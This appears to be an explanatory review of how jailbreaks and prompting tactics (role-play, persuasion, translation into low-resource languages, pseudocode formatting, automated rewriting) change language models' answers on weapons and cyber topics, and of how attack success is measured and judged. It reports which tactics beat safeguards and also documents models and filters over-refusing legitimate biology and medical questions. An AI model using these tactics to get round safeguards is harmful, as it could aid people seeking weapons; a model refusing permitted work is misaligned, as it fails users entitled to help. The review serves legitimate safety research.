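# How jailbreaks and other prompting tactics change language models' answers on hazardous topics

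## What happens when a model is asked a hazardous question

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions on almost any subject, including some where a detailed answer could help someone cause serious harm. These hazardous topics are mainly biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add other safeguards, but a model may still refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. A prompting tactic is any way of wording or setting up a request. A jailbreak is a prompting tactic meant to get an answer that the model's safeguards would otherwise prevent.

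In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave two requests to the company's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both requests sought the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but one read like an engineering exercise and the other asked more bluntly how to do it. o3 answered the first in full and refused the second outright. Neither request stated a purpose, but o3 inferred one from the wording. In its reasoning, it treated the first request as a technical calculation and the second as a request for help with an explosive device.

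### From request to answer

A commercial assistant consists of several programs, including the language model. A user's question often goes first to a classifier, a separate model that checks requests or responses and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that instead reroutes the biology requests it flags from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so the user still gets a reply. A check made before the model responds can use only the request and the conversation before it.

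If the request passes, it reaches the trained model, which can refuse, answer, or answer in part. The system then checks what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two versions of this check. In every conversation, a fast classifier flags messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower "safety reasoner", a model that compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the numbers inside the model as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text, runs a second check, and then blocks the answer or lets it continue. Checking outputs can catch a dangerous answer even when the request sounded innocent.

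OpenAI can also act on the user's account by adding monitoring, switching the user to a model setting that refuses more, or banning them. Its stated hypothesis is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about any single answer that slips past one layer.

A block by a classifier and a refusal by the model can look much the same to the user. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two for routine biology tasks adapted from published research. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model declined 4%. Because the filter acted first, the test can't show how the model would have handled the blocked tasks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on a test of biology refusals changed from one day to the next, which the organization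 takes as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards. A refusal rate therefore applies to a particular system on the date it was tested, and may reflect the filter more than the model.

### Refusal training and the gaps it leaves

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and picks up facts, languages and formats along the way. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Developers then add refusal training. They show the model examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals and other requests paired with answers, and then reward it for correctly choosing whether to refuse or answer. This training changes how the model responds to a request but does not reliably remove the knowledge it would use to answer.

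Yuan and colleagues call this approach brittle because it teaches a model when to refuse but little about what makes an answer unsafe. The model learns to sort requests by their apparent intent, which the user can control through wording.

Some refusals depend more on superficial cues, such as vocabulary, than on the hazard itself. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the replies used in safety training into a refusal statement and the reason for refusing. Stock openings in those replies made models more sensitive to superficial cues, even when the openings contained no explicit refusal. Wintermute and colleagues found something similar in deployed systems. They ran 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard in the attached data on 16 combinations of model and agent software. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous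 ones. Combinations that refused many of one kind also refused many of the other (correlation 0.91), and the researchers concluded that vocabulary was triggering both. Most of these refusals came from providers' filters, so the result is more informative about those filters than about the trained models.

The best-known account of why jailbreaks work, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), is older than any of these systems. It proposed two causes and tested them mainly on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

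Wei and colleagues named the first cause competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a developer has taught a model to end every answer about headaches with advice to see a doctor if the pain lasts, and a user asks for a remedy in exactly three words. The model can't both keep to the limit and give the advice, so its answer depends on which training had the stronger effect. A jailbreak of this type adds harmless-looking instructions to a dangerous request, chosen so that refusing would break them. Wei and colleagues confirmed that these instructions caused the harmful answers. When they replaced the key wording of one jailbreak with something neutral, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers it had given before. When they reversed the instructions in another, GPT-4 gave no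 harmful answers to any prompt in their set.

The second cause, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining is broader than safety training. If the headache model's examples with the doctor's advice were all in English, it would answer a question in Icelandic competently, because its pretraining included Icelandic, but it would leave out the advice, because those examples did not. Jailbreaks exploit this gap by putting a request into a form that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover.

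Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train for. They added that larger models could make the mismatch worse, because they understand more forms of text. Later results suggest that training aimed directly at the problem can greatly reduce it. OpenAI reports that, on a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-6 Astra refused unsafe help 97.3% of the time, against 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to defeat earlier models, although half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to produce Astra's training data. OpenAI still calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models".

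### One question, several askers

Even a model that interpreted every request perfectly might not be able to tell from the request alone whether it is dangerous, because some knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom.

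A student revising for an exam, a vaccine researcher, and someone planning an attack might all use the same words to ask how a particular virus enters human cells, and the attacker has good reason to sound like the other two.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) measures the overlap between ordinary and hazardous questions. It arranges questions along a line from ordinary virology to WMDP-Bio, a set of test questions that stands in for hazardous biological knowledge. About 43% of the ordinary virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous set. In that region, models with standard refusal training were as likely to refuse an ordinary question as a hazardous one at the same point on the line, and the refusal rate reached 100% for both. An alternative training method kept refusals of the ordinary questions to about a third, even for those closest to the hazardous set, so some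 over-blocking (refusing or blocking harmless requests) is avoidable.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports real refusals like the one in the student example. The model refused anatomy, physiology and pharmacology questions of the sort that medical students face every year. The researchers could not determine from outside Anthropic whether its biology classifier caused the refusals. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, and it narrowed the classifier in August 2026.

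Developers increasingly vet users such as the vaccine researcher, which gives them information that the wording of a question can't. OpenAI offers the biology model described in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organizations must apply for Mythos.

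Where no such information exists, developers have to choose how cautious to be, and their choices differ widely. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 prompts about protein design, which kept the task constant while varying the risk posed by the target protein. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

### Willingness and ability

A refusal shows that a model is unwilling to answer, but not whether it could have answered well. Willingness means whether a model will answer at all, and ability means whether its answer is correct and useful.

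Willingness and ability to answer are also separate in training, though not independent, since training meant to change willingness can evidently reduce ability somewhat. Besides refusing for safety, models learn to decline questions they lack the knowledge to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to do both. Training safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second produced high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced the models' general capability and the correctness of their answers. The reverse order preserved both capability and correctness.

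Elicitation is any attempt to get the best answer a model can give, whether or not the model would refuse by default. Testers use it to find out what a model is capable of, for example by giving the model web search or more time to reason. A jailbreak is narrower because it targets the model's safeguards, and it can get a model to answer without making the answer any good.

The cleanest way to measure a model's ability is to test a "helpful-only" version, which developers keep without the safeguards, so that willingness to answer doesn't affect the result. Anthropic explains in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that refusals lowered scores on several of its chemical and biological tests, so it took some of the results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. In its human-run tests, participants generally used such a snapshot with extended reasoning, web search and research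 tools, which is elicitation without a jailbreak. OpenAI's jailbreak tests instead use the main model without the production classifiers but with its refusal training intact.

A helpful-only model is an imperfect measure of capability. Anthropic's helpful-only model still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, which the company judged too few to change its conclusions. But without such a model, a tester who gets a wrong answer from a jailbroken model cannot tell whether the model was incapable of answering correctly or the jailbreak caused the error. A refusal also doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running harmful influence campaigns, the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version did not refuse, but it performed well below the level needed to run such an operation by itself.

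A hazardous question can thus end in one of four ways. The simplest is a refusal, which leaves ability unknown.

In a partial answer, the model gives some help and withholds the rest. OpenAI now trains models to do this, using a method it calls safe-completion. During training, each response to a safety-related request gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little, so the model gets the highest reward by helping as far as the rules allow. GPT-5 declined to supply the figures when given the pyrotechnics request that o3 had answered in full. Instead, it pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. Weidener and colleagues found less controlled partial answers in nine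 of 18 leading models, which hedged and then helped anyway on dual-use prompts. How much this matters depends on what information the model gave.

An empty jailbreak is a response that does not refuse but gives nothing useful, because it is vague, wrong or about something else. Wei and colleagues mention that a model asked about a bomb might describe a bath bomb. To give a useful answer, a model must be both willing to respond and able to write something correct and detailed enough to help.

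Judging whether a jailbroken model's answer is useful takes knowledge of the subject, and many tests do not attempt it. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response as a successful attack without scoring its accuracy, though they said the responses often looked informative.

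## How testers score a changed answer

Testers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a judge scores it as having worked. The judge can be a person, a simple program or another language model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a public set of harmful requests with its own scoring procedure, define the rate for one harmful behavior *y* as

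ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

Here each *xᵢ* is one of the *N* prompts that try to draw out the behavior, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's response to it, and *c* is the judge, which gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A rate of 30% means the judge counted 30 of every 100 responses as successes. Studies differ in their questions, the length of response they allow, the number of tries they allow and what their judges count as a success. Any of these differences can change the rate a great deal.

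### The questions and the number of tries

*A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set written by a language model, are for bomb-making instructions. A model that handles that subject badly loses points on all 24. Other sets include questions that models answer without any jailbreak, such as one about marijuana edibles, and at least one that no model should be able to answer because it requires classified information about nuclear weapons. Easy questions raise every tactic's success rate, while unanswerable ones raise it only if the judge gives credit for invented answers.

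HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors in seven categories, one of which covers chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Some of the requests come with a document or an image, which makes them almost impossible to answer with a search engine, so a success on one is better evidence that the model gives an attacker something new. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the judge was a program searching for set phrases, the length at which testers cut off a response could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, the word fragments in which models write.

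The number of tries matters at least as much. Many studies give a tactic several tries at a question and count a success if any of them works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect for the simplest case, where every try has the same independent chance *p* of success. The chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. A tactic that works once in a hundred tries would reach about 60% after 90 tries, twice the score of a tactic that works 30% of the time on the first try.

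In a test with no jailbreak, researchers put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 100 times each in the original wording. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its responses varied. A search for refusal phrases found that every request got at least one response with no such phrase. A stricter judge counted 25 of the 50 requests (50%) as successes, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model would refuse the same request every time.

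In another experiment, the ranking of two tactics reversed when the researchers changed the number of tries each got. A tactic that repeatedly rewrites the request got 25 responses and beat one that sets the request in a fictional scenario, which got one, by 64% to 32%. When both got five, the fictional tactic won by 66% to 16%. The researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting tactic could run, so the number of responses does not explain the whole reversal. The models were small and old, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to current ones, but more tries still give a tactic more chances to succeed.

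*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which tactic is stronger, rest on rates that are not comparable.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

The choice of judge caused a well-known dispute over a jailbreak. Yong and colleagues reported in 2023 that translating requests into Scots Gaelic, a language with little text for models to learn from, got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. As an example, they showed the opening of a response that seemed to give bomb-making instructions.

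When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. GPT-4 had stopped refusing the bomb request, but its full responses contained no actionable information about explosives. Souly and colleagues list the Gaelic study among several that counted a response as a success if it did not explicitly refuse.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the size of this error on newer data. They translated 50 requests into four languages, including Scots Gaelic, and tested three small open models, which gave 150 cases. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), while a language model that scored the same tactic for usefulness counted four (2.7%). Translation ranked first among eight tactics by the phrase search and last by the usefulness scores. The researchers reviewed 50 responses from one of the open models and found that 31 merely translated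 the request back into English, apparently because the model took translation to be the task.

Judges differ in more than strictness, so readers can't compare their scores just by adjusting for how strict each one is. A third judge in the same study, a classifier trained on human preferences, scored translation at 62.7% and the fictional-scenario tactic at zero, while the usefulness judge scored that tactic at 37.3%.

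### Scoring an answer for its usefulness

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT, a question set and a judge, to measure how much a response would help the person asking. The 313 questions fall into six categories, including illegal goods, violence and disinformation. The researchers checked that leading models refused every question, that a moderately capable model could answer each one, and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This last condition makes the responses easy to grade and safe to publish. It also means the questions require much less expertise than dangerous weapons questions do.

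The judge is a language model that follows a rubric, a written set of scoring instructions. It reads the question and the response, reasons in writing about how well one answers the other, and then gives three ratings. The first is 1 if the response refuses and 0 if it does not. The others rate how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, which the program rescales to run from 0 to 1. The score is

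(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Suppose a response does not refuse, and the judge rates it 2 out of 5 for being specific and 4 out of 5 for being convincing. These ratings rescale to 0.25 and 0.75, so the response scores (1 − 0) × (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. A program that only searches for refusal phrases would score it 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a response that agrees to help but gets the lowest rating on both scales.

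The average can hide important differences. A response that sounds fully convincing but contains no specifics also scores 0.5, though it would help an attacker very little. Researchers who want a yes-or-no result have to choose a cutoff. Nguyen and colleagues counted only scores above 0.5 as successes, so this response would be a failure in their study but half a success in an average of the raw scores.

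### Comparing judges with people

Souly and colleagues compared nine judges with human ratings to find out which could be trusted. They applied 17 prompting tactics to 60 of their questions and collected responses from four models. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the first three models, so the researchers added a fourth, Dolphin, which had been trained to undo its safety training, to make sure the sample contained some truly harmful answers. Five paid labelers rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median. This gave them 1,361 labeled responses.

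The table shows results for five of the judges, with all scores from 0 to 1. Bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, so a positive figure means the judge overstated success. The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of the tactics matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal.

| Judge | Bias | Average size of error | Match with human ranking |
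|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench's judge | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by almost half the scale, and the tactics it ranked high tended to be ones that people ranked low. Souly and colleagues attribute this to a loss of ability, since the tactics that best overcame refusals also tended to make the answers worse.

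HarmBench's judge, which did almost as well as StrongREJECT's rubric, is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained specifically to score responses. Mazeika and colleagues tested it on kinds of responses that many older judges got wrong, including some that begin with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text about a different subject.

The low bias of the two best judges is partly due to the sample. People gave many of the responses a zero, and the rubric came close on those, with an average score of 0.039. On responses that people thought at least partly harmful, the rubric was off by 0.196 on average and HarmBench's judge by 0.239. Errors that large matter when scoring the partial answers that many models now give on hazardous topics.

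### What newer judges change

These results date from 2024, and later tests have used harder examples. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, start from the observation that jailbreaks fill responses with irrelevant material, which can distract a judge. Their program first splits a response into units of meaning and selects those that bear on the original question. It scores the selection for relevance and conciseness, and combines the two as

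quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

where β sets the penalty for padding. The program uses this feedback to revise the selection and stops when a revision no longer improves the quality score, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. A final judge then sees only the question and the selected passages. The selection accounts for much of the gain in accuracy. The final judge alone was right 87.9% of the time, a single round of selection raised this to 90.9%, and the full procedure reached 97.3%.

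The test behind these figures contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, with obvious refusals removed. The researchers labeled a response a success only if the model had understood the request and answered it completely and clearly. Only 73 qualified, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would be right 77.9% of the time. One published judge, based on the safety classifier Llama Guard, got exactly that score because it identified none of the successes.

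By that standard, StrongREJECT did poorly at 80.9%. It missed about three quarters of the successful jailbreaks, so in this test it understated how often jailbreaks succeeded. A version of HarmBench's judge that used GPT-4o mini in place of the trained model scored 79.7%. It caught 81% of the successes, but nearly half of the responses it flagged as successes were failures.

JailMeter lost its lead in an outside test. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judges on the same 330 responses, using a newer language model for every judge that needed one. JADES, which breaks a harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, came first with 95.2%. StrongREJECT's rubric rose to 93.0%, also ahead of JailMeter. JADES and StrongREJECT again ranked first and second on another set of 400 responses that included refusals, with 92.3% and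 89.5%. The rubric's weak result in the JailMeter test therefore seems to have come largely from the model that applied it. A rubric's published accuracy may not hold when a different model applies it.

Even the best of these judges makes enough mistakes to affect a reported rate. JADES scored 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes on the larger set. If a tactic never worked but a tester tried it ten times per question, and the judge's errors were independent, the tactic would appear to succeed on about 45% of questions. The actual inflation should be smaller, because a judge that misreads one response will tend to misread similar ones, so its errors are probably not independent.

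The two test sets also define success differently. JailMeter's labels require a complete answer, so a response that gives only some of the requested help counts as a failure. The larger set has a separate label for partial success, and Mu counted those responses as successes. Neither rule is obviously right for hazardous topics, because part of a procedure may be harmless or may be the part an attacker lacked.

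Stronger models can still be biased judges. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) compared model judges with human raters on one jailbreak. GPT-5 overstated the jailbreak's success rate by 25 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 15. The sample had only 20 responses, so these gaps amount to five and three responses.

A judge also has to compare the response with the tester's original question. When Huang and colleagues rescored older tactics, the success rates for some fell well below the published ones. Most of these tactics restate, split up or repeatedly rewrite a request, which can turn it into a different question that the model answers without refusing.

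### Answers that sound expert but are false

An empty jailbreak is easy to spot when the text is incoherent, but much harder when it is fluent, detailed and wrong. Mei, Liu and colleagues argue in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* that many of the jailbreaks that current tests record may be hallucinations (false content that a model invents) that evaluators mistake for real breaches.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested judges on this directly. They wrote 50 harmful questions and answers based on real knowledge about drugs, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud. They then replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the real knowledge with false information, while keeping the malicious tone. A judge that checked the facts should have flagged fewer answers as the share of false information rose.

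The share of answers that the judges flagged fell only slightly until the answers contained no real knowledge, and often stayed high even then. The researchers combined five published sets of judging instructions with four models, and in 15 of the 20 combinations the judge still called more than half of the completely false answers successful jailbreaks. With the instructions from JailbreakBench, another public test set, the figure was 98% to 100% for every model. One combination flagged none of the false answers, but the judges also disagreed about the fully accurate ones, so a low figure does not prove that a judge was checking facts.

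The models had little ability to check whether the answers were accurate. When Yan and colleagues asked the same four models whether statements about these crimes were true or false, they were right between 62% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are now well behind the best available, so a current model would probably do better. The experiment didn't include the judges from StrongREJECT and HarmBench, but StrongREJECT's rubric has no separate check for truth, so a judge without expertise can give a false answer full marks for being specific and convincing.

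Human raters can make the same mistake. The StrongREJECT study used 1,361 labels to measure how closely a judge agrees with five paid labelers. That agreement is good evidence of the judge's accuracy only where the labelers could tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is partly why the researchers chose questions with easily checked answers. Five non-specialists could all misjudge an answer about growing a dangerous pathogen, even if they agreed with each other and with the judge.

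Scoring each question against its own criteria would help. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and concluded that the lack of such criteria had led to misleading results. It supplies guidelines for each question in its own set. The JailMeter paper argues that fixed guidelines can be too restrictive for open-ended questions. A more basic difficulty for hazardous topics is that someone with the right expertise has to write the criteria, and a detailed answer key to a weapons question is itself hazardous.

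Yan and colleagues see one benefit in judges being poor at assessing facts. Many automated jailbreaks use a judge's feedback to improve the next attempt. If the judge rewards a malicious tone, the process will produce text that sounds more malicious but is no more useful. This weakness gives no protection against an attacker who can check the answers independently.

### Refusals that follow unsafe reasoning

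The judges described so far score only the final answer, so they miss anything unsafe in the reasoning that many current models write out first. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored the reasoning and the answer separately for 15 reasoning models, using about 41,000 prompts per model. Two language models rated each part on twenty safety principles from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most severe violation, and the researchers averaged their ratings. A part counted as unsafe if it scored 4 or more on any principle.

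A response is a leak when its reasoning is unsafe but its answer is safe. In one example, a small open model called GLM-Z1-9B was asked about poisoning someone. Its answer refused and suggested a crisis line, but its reasoning had already covered types of poison and ways to avoid detection. An escape is the opposite, with harmless-looking reasoning and an unsafe answer. When asked to list recipes that might exist in a video game, the same model reasoned about the game's setting and then gave instructions for real weapons. A tester who checked only the reasoning would have missed the unsafe answer.

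For each of the 15 models, the reasoning scored as less safe on average than the answer. The largest difference, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only 0.0278 on the five-point scale. Li and colleagues explain that most prompts produced little harm in either the reasoning or the answer, and that serious failures were rare and concentrated in a few models, chiefly three small open ones. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts, two of those three gave unsafe answers slightly more often than unsafe reasoning. Tests that score only answers can miss leaks in the reasoning, but these averages are not evidence that leaks are common in the strongest models.

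How much a leak matters depends on who can read the reasoning. If the developer shows it to the user, the user sees the leaked content before the refusal. If the reasoning goes only to a log or another program, fewer people can see it. The ratings also covered far more than hazardous topics, and misinformation had the highest risk scores overall. They measured how severe a violation was but not whether the content was correct, so a leaked procedure may be as false or useless as the answer in an empty jailbreak.

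## How much different prompting tactics change the answers

An attack success rate shows how much a tactic adds only if testers also ask the model the same questions without it. Public repositories list more than 200 jailbreaks, most of which fall into five broad kinds. Some change the stated purpose of a request or the role the model is asked to play. Others change the language, change the format of the answer, spread the request over a longer conversation, or use another program to rewrite the request automatically until the model answers. Many jailbreaks combine several of these, so comparisons between kinds are rough.

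### The average tactic and the best tactic

In 2024, Souly and colleagues compared 37 tactics using their StrongREJECT questions and rubric, which scores a response's usefulness from 0 to 1. They tested each tactic on all 313 questions with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B, all of which refuse these questions by default.

Most of the tactics worked poorly. On GPT-4o, only two averaged above 0.5, and the best reached 0.74. On Llama-3.1 70B, more than half scored below 0.1. The scores were usually well below the success rates the tactics' inventors had published. The strongest tactics used a second language model, either to keep revising the request or to persuade the target model to help.

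Souly and colleagues then calculated the average score an attacker would get by trying every tactic on each question and keeping the best result. The average rose to 0.95 for GPT-4o, 0.99 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.96 for Llama-3.1 70B.

The two calculations differ only in where the maximum comes in. If *s*(*t*, *i*) is the score of tactic *t* on question *i*, and there are *N* questions, then

average for one tactic = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ *s*(*t*, *i*)

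best tactic per question = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ maxₜ *s*(*t*, *i*)

If each of ten tactics gets a perfect answer on a different tenth of the questions and nothing on the rest, every tactic averages 0.1, and so does the whole set. But an attacker who tries all ten on each question and keeps the best answer scores 1.0.

An average over tactics estimates what happens when someone picks a jailbreak without knowing which ones work. It also depends on which tactics the testers included, so adding twenty weak ones would lower the average without making the model any safer. The best-per-question score cannot fall when tactics are added, and it is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could get. This worst case matters more to a developer deciding whether a safeguard will hold.

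The worst case has its own bias, though, because taking the highest of 37 scores also favors lucky responses and those the judge mistakenly scored too high. The attacker also has to recognize the good answer among the 37. This is easy for StrongREJECT's questions, whose answers are simple to check, but for a question about a pathogen it may take expertise that the attacker lacks.

Small differences between tactics mean little in either calculation. Souly and colleagues estimate that a tactic's average over the 313 questions has a margin of error of up to ±0.046 at 90% confidence.

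### Where a plain request already works

The models in the StrongREJECT comparison refused when asked plainly, so nearly any score above zero was an increase. On some other test sets, models answer plain requests more often. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 tactics against nine models on 160 questions that break providers' usage policies, and also asked every question plainly. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses. Plain requests succeeded 42% of the time on average, and the tactics about 54%.

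The modest overall gain comes from large changes in opposite directions. These are seven of the 16 categories:

| Category | Plain request | Average of the tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 3% | 42% |
| Terrorist content | 8% | 37% |
| Physical harm | 10% | 42% |
| Malicious software | 15% | 47% |
| Adult content | 83% | 64% |
| Impersonation | 88% | 64% |
| Disclosure of AI use | 94% | 67% |

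The average tactic raised the success rate by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points where models normally refuse, but lowered it where they normally answer. This effect was strong enough on Llama 3.1 (the small 8-billion-parameter version) that the average tactic did worse than no tactic, by 26% to 39%. Chu and colleagues think the model's safety training made it react to the jailbreak text as well as to the question.

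Hazardous topics belong in the upper half of this table, so the 12-point average gain badly understates the effect of jailbreaks on them. To interpret a success rate for a mixed set of questions, readers also need the success rate for plain requests in each category.

### Purpose and role

The oldest jailbreaks are fixed passages of text, shared online, that tell the model to play a role. Chu and colleagues tested the three with the most votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. One succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 100% on DeepSeek-V3, but never on Llama 3. None of the three ever worked on Llama 3.1, although a plain request to that model succeeded 39% of the time.

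Developers can read a fixed jailbreak passage and train models against it, so I would expect it to become less effective. Its success rate therefore applies only to one model on one date. The same is true of tactics that append strings of characters found by computer search. In the StrongREJECT comparison, one such tactic averaged 0.70 on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 0.23 on GPT-4o and 0.05 on Llama-3.1 70B. Souly and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the newer models against such strings.

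Giving the model reasons to help has remained more effective, probably because there is no fixed wording to recognize. Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on *LJ-Bench*, a set of 630 questions about crime. It worked almost as well on every Gemini model as a tactic that revised its request over many rounds, even though it used only five persuasive techniques and no revision. Persuasion was also among the strongest tactics in the StrongREJECT comparison, which used different questions and a different judge.

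### Language

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) ran the largest of these language tests. They wrote 500 prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Urdu. Ten models answered every version, giving 60,000 responses. GPT-4o labeled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

The study's headline result is that a model's responses got the same label in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. This is a very strict standard, so the low figure doesn't mean that changing the language nearly always changes the answer. If each translation independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. A looser measure of consistency in the same study ranged from 58.0% for a small Mistral model to 84.8% for Grok-3.

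The judge, GPT-4o, must also cause some of the disagreement. Bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of its labels, and their agreement with it was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the annotators used each of the four labels about as often as GPT-4o did, they disagreed with it on roughly a quarter of the responses. With that much noise, even a model that behaved identically in every language would often fail to get 12 matching labels.

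Responses still differed between languages, and differed more between models. Responses in Hindi and Marathi were more often safe, while those in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi were more often refusals or ambiguous. Weak command of a language can therefore make a model either more or less cautious. The small Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. Across all the languages, 1.0% of Grok-3's responses were unsafe, compared with 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20.7% for GPT-4o mini and 49.5% for Qwen 1.5.

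IndicSafe is mostly about social harms such as caste discrimination and religious hatred. Only 51 of the 500 prompts ask for harmful instructions and 125 are harmless controls, so the figures can't be applied to weapons questions. The prompts are what an ordinary speaker of the language might write, and the paper doesn't use translation as a jailbreak.

Chu and colleagues tested translation into Zulu as a jailbreak. It succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4, but only 4% on ChatGLM3 and 1% on PaLM 2, where plain requests succeeded far more often. They attribute this to only the more capable models knowing enough Zulu to answer. If so, models will become more vulnerable to this jailbreak as their language skills improve, unless safety training keeps up.

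The 76% figure is uncertain, however, because judges have disagreed more about translation than about any other kind of tactic, as in the dispute over Scots Gaelic.

### Answer format

The main evidence on answer format comes from TechHazardQA, a 2024 set of about 7,745 harmful questions on seven subjects, including biotechnology, nuclear terrorism and cybersecurity. In *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) asked four open models to answer each question once in ordinary prose and once in pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. GPT-4 then judged whether each response raised ethical concerns.

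For questions on chemical and biological weapons, the share of responses judged harmful was:

| Model | Prose | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 7.7% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 14.9% | 83.5% |
| Mistral-V2 | 78.7% | 78.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 85.8% | 71.9% |

The two Llama models had been through safety training, and the change of format undid much of it. They gave more harmful answers in pseudocode than in prose on all seven subjects, while Mixtral gave more in prose on all seven. In Banerjee and colleagues' table, Mistral-V2 gave more harmful answers in prose on four subjects and in pseudocode on the other three, where the gap was less than seven points. They write, however, that it gave far more harmful answers in pseudocode on most subjects.

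This fits what Chu and colleagues found with plain requests. A tactic can only recover answers that a model was withholding, and the Mistral models withheld little. Mistral-V2 also generated the questions. Mismatched generalization would explain the Llama results well.

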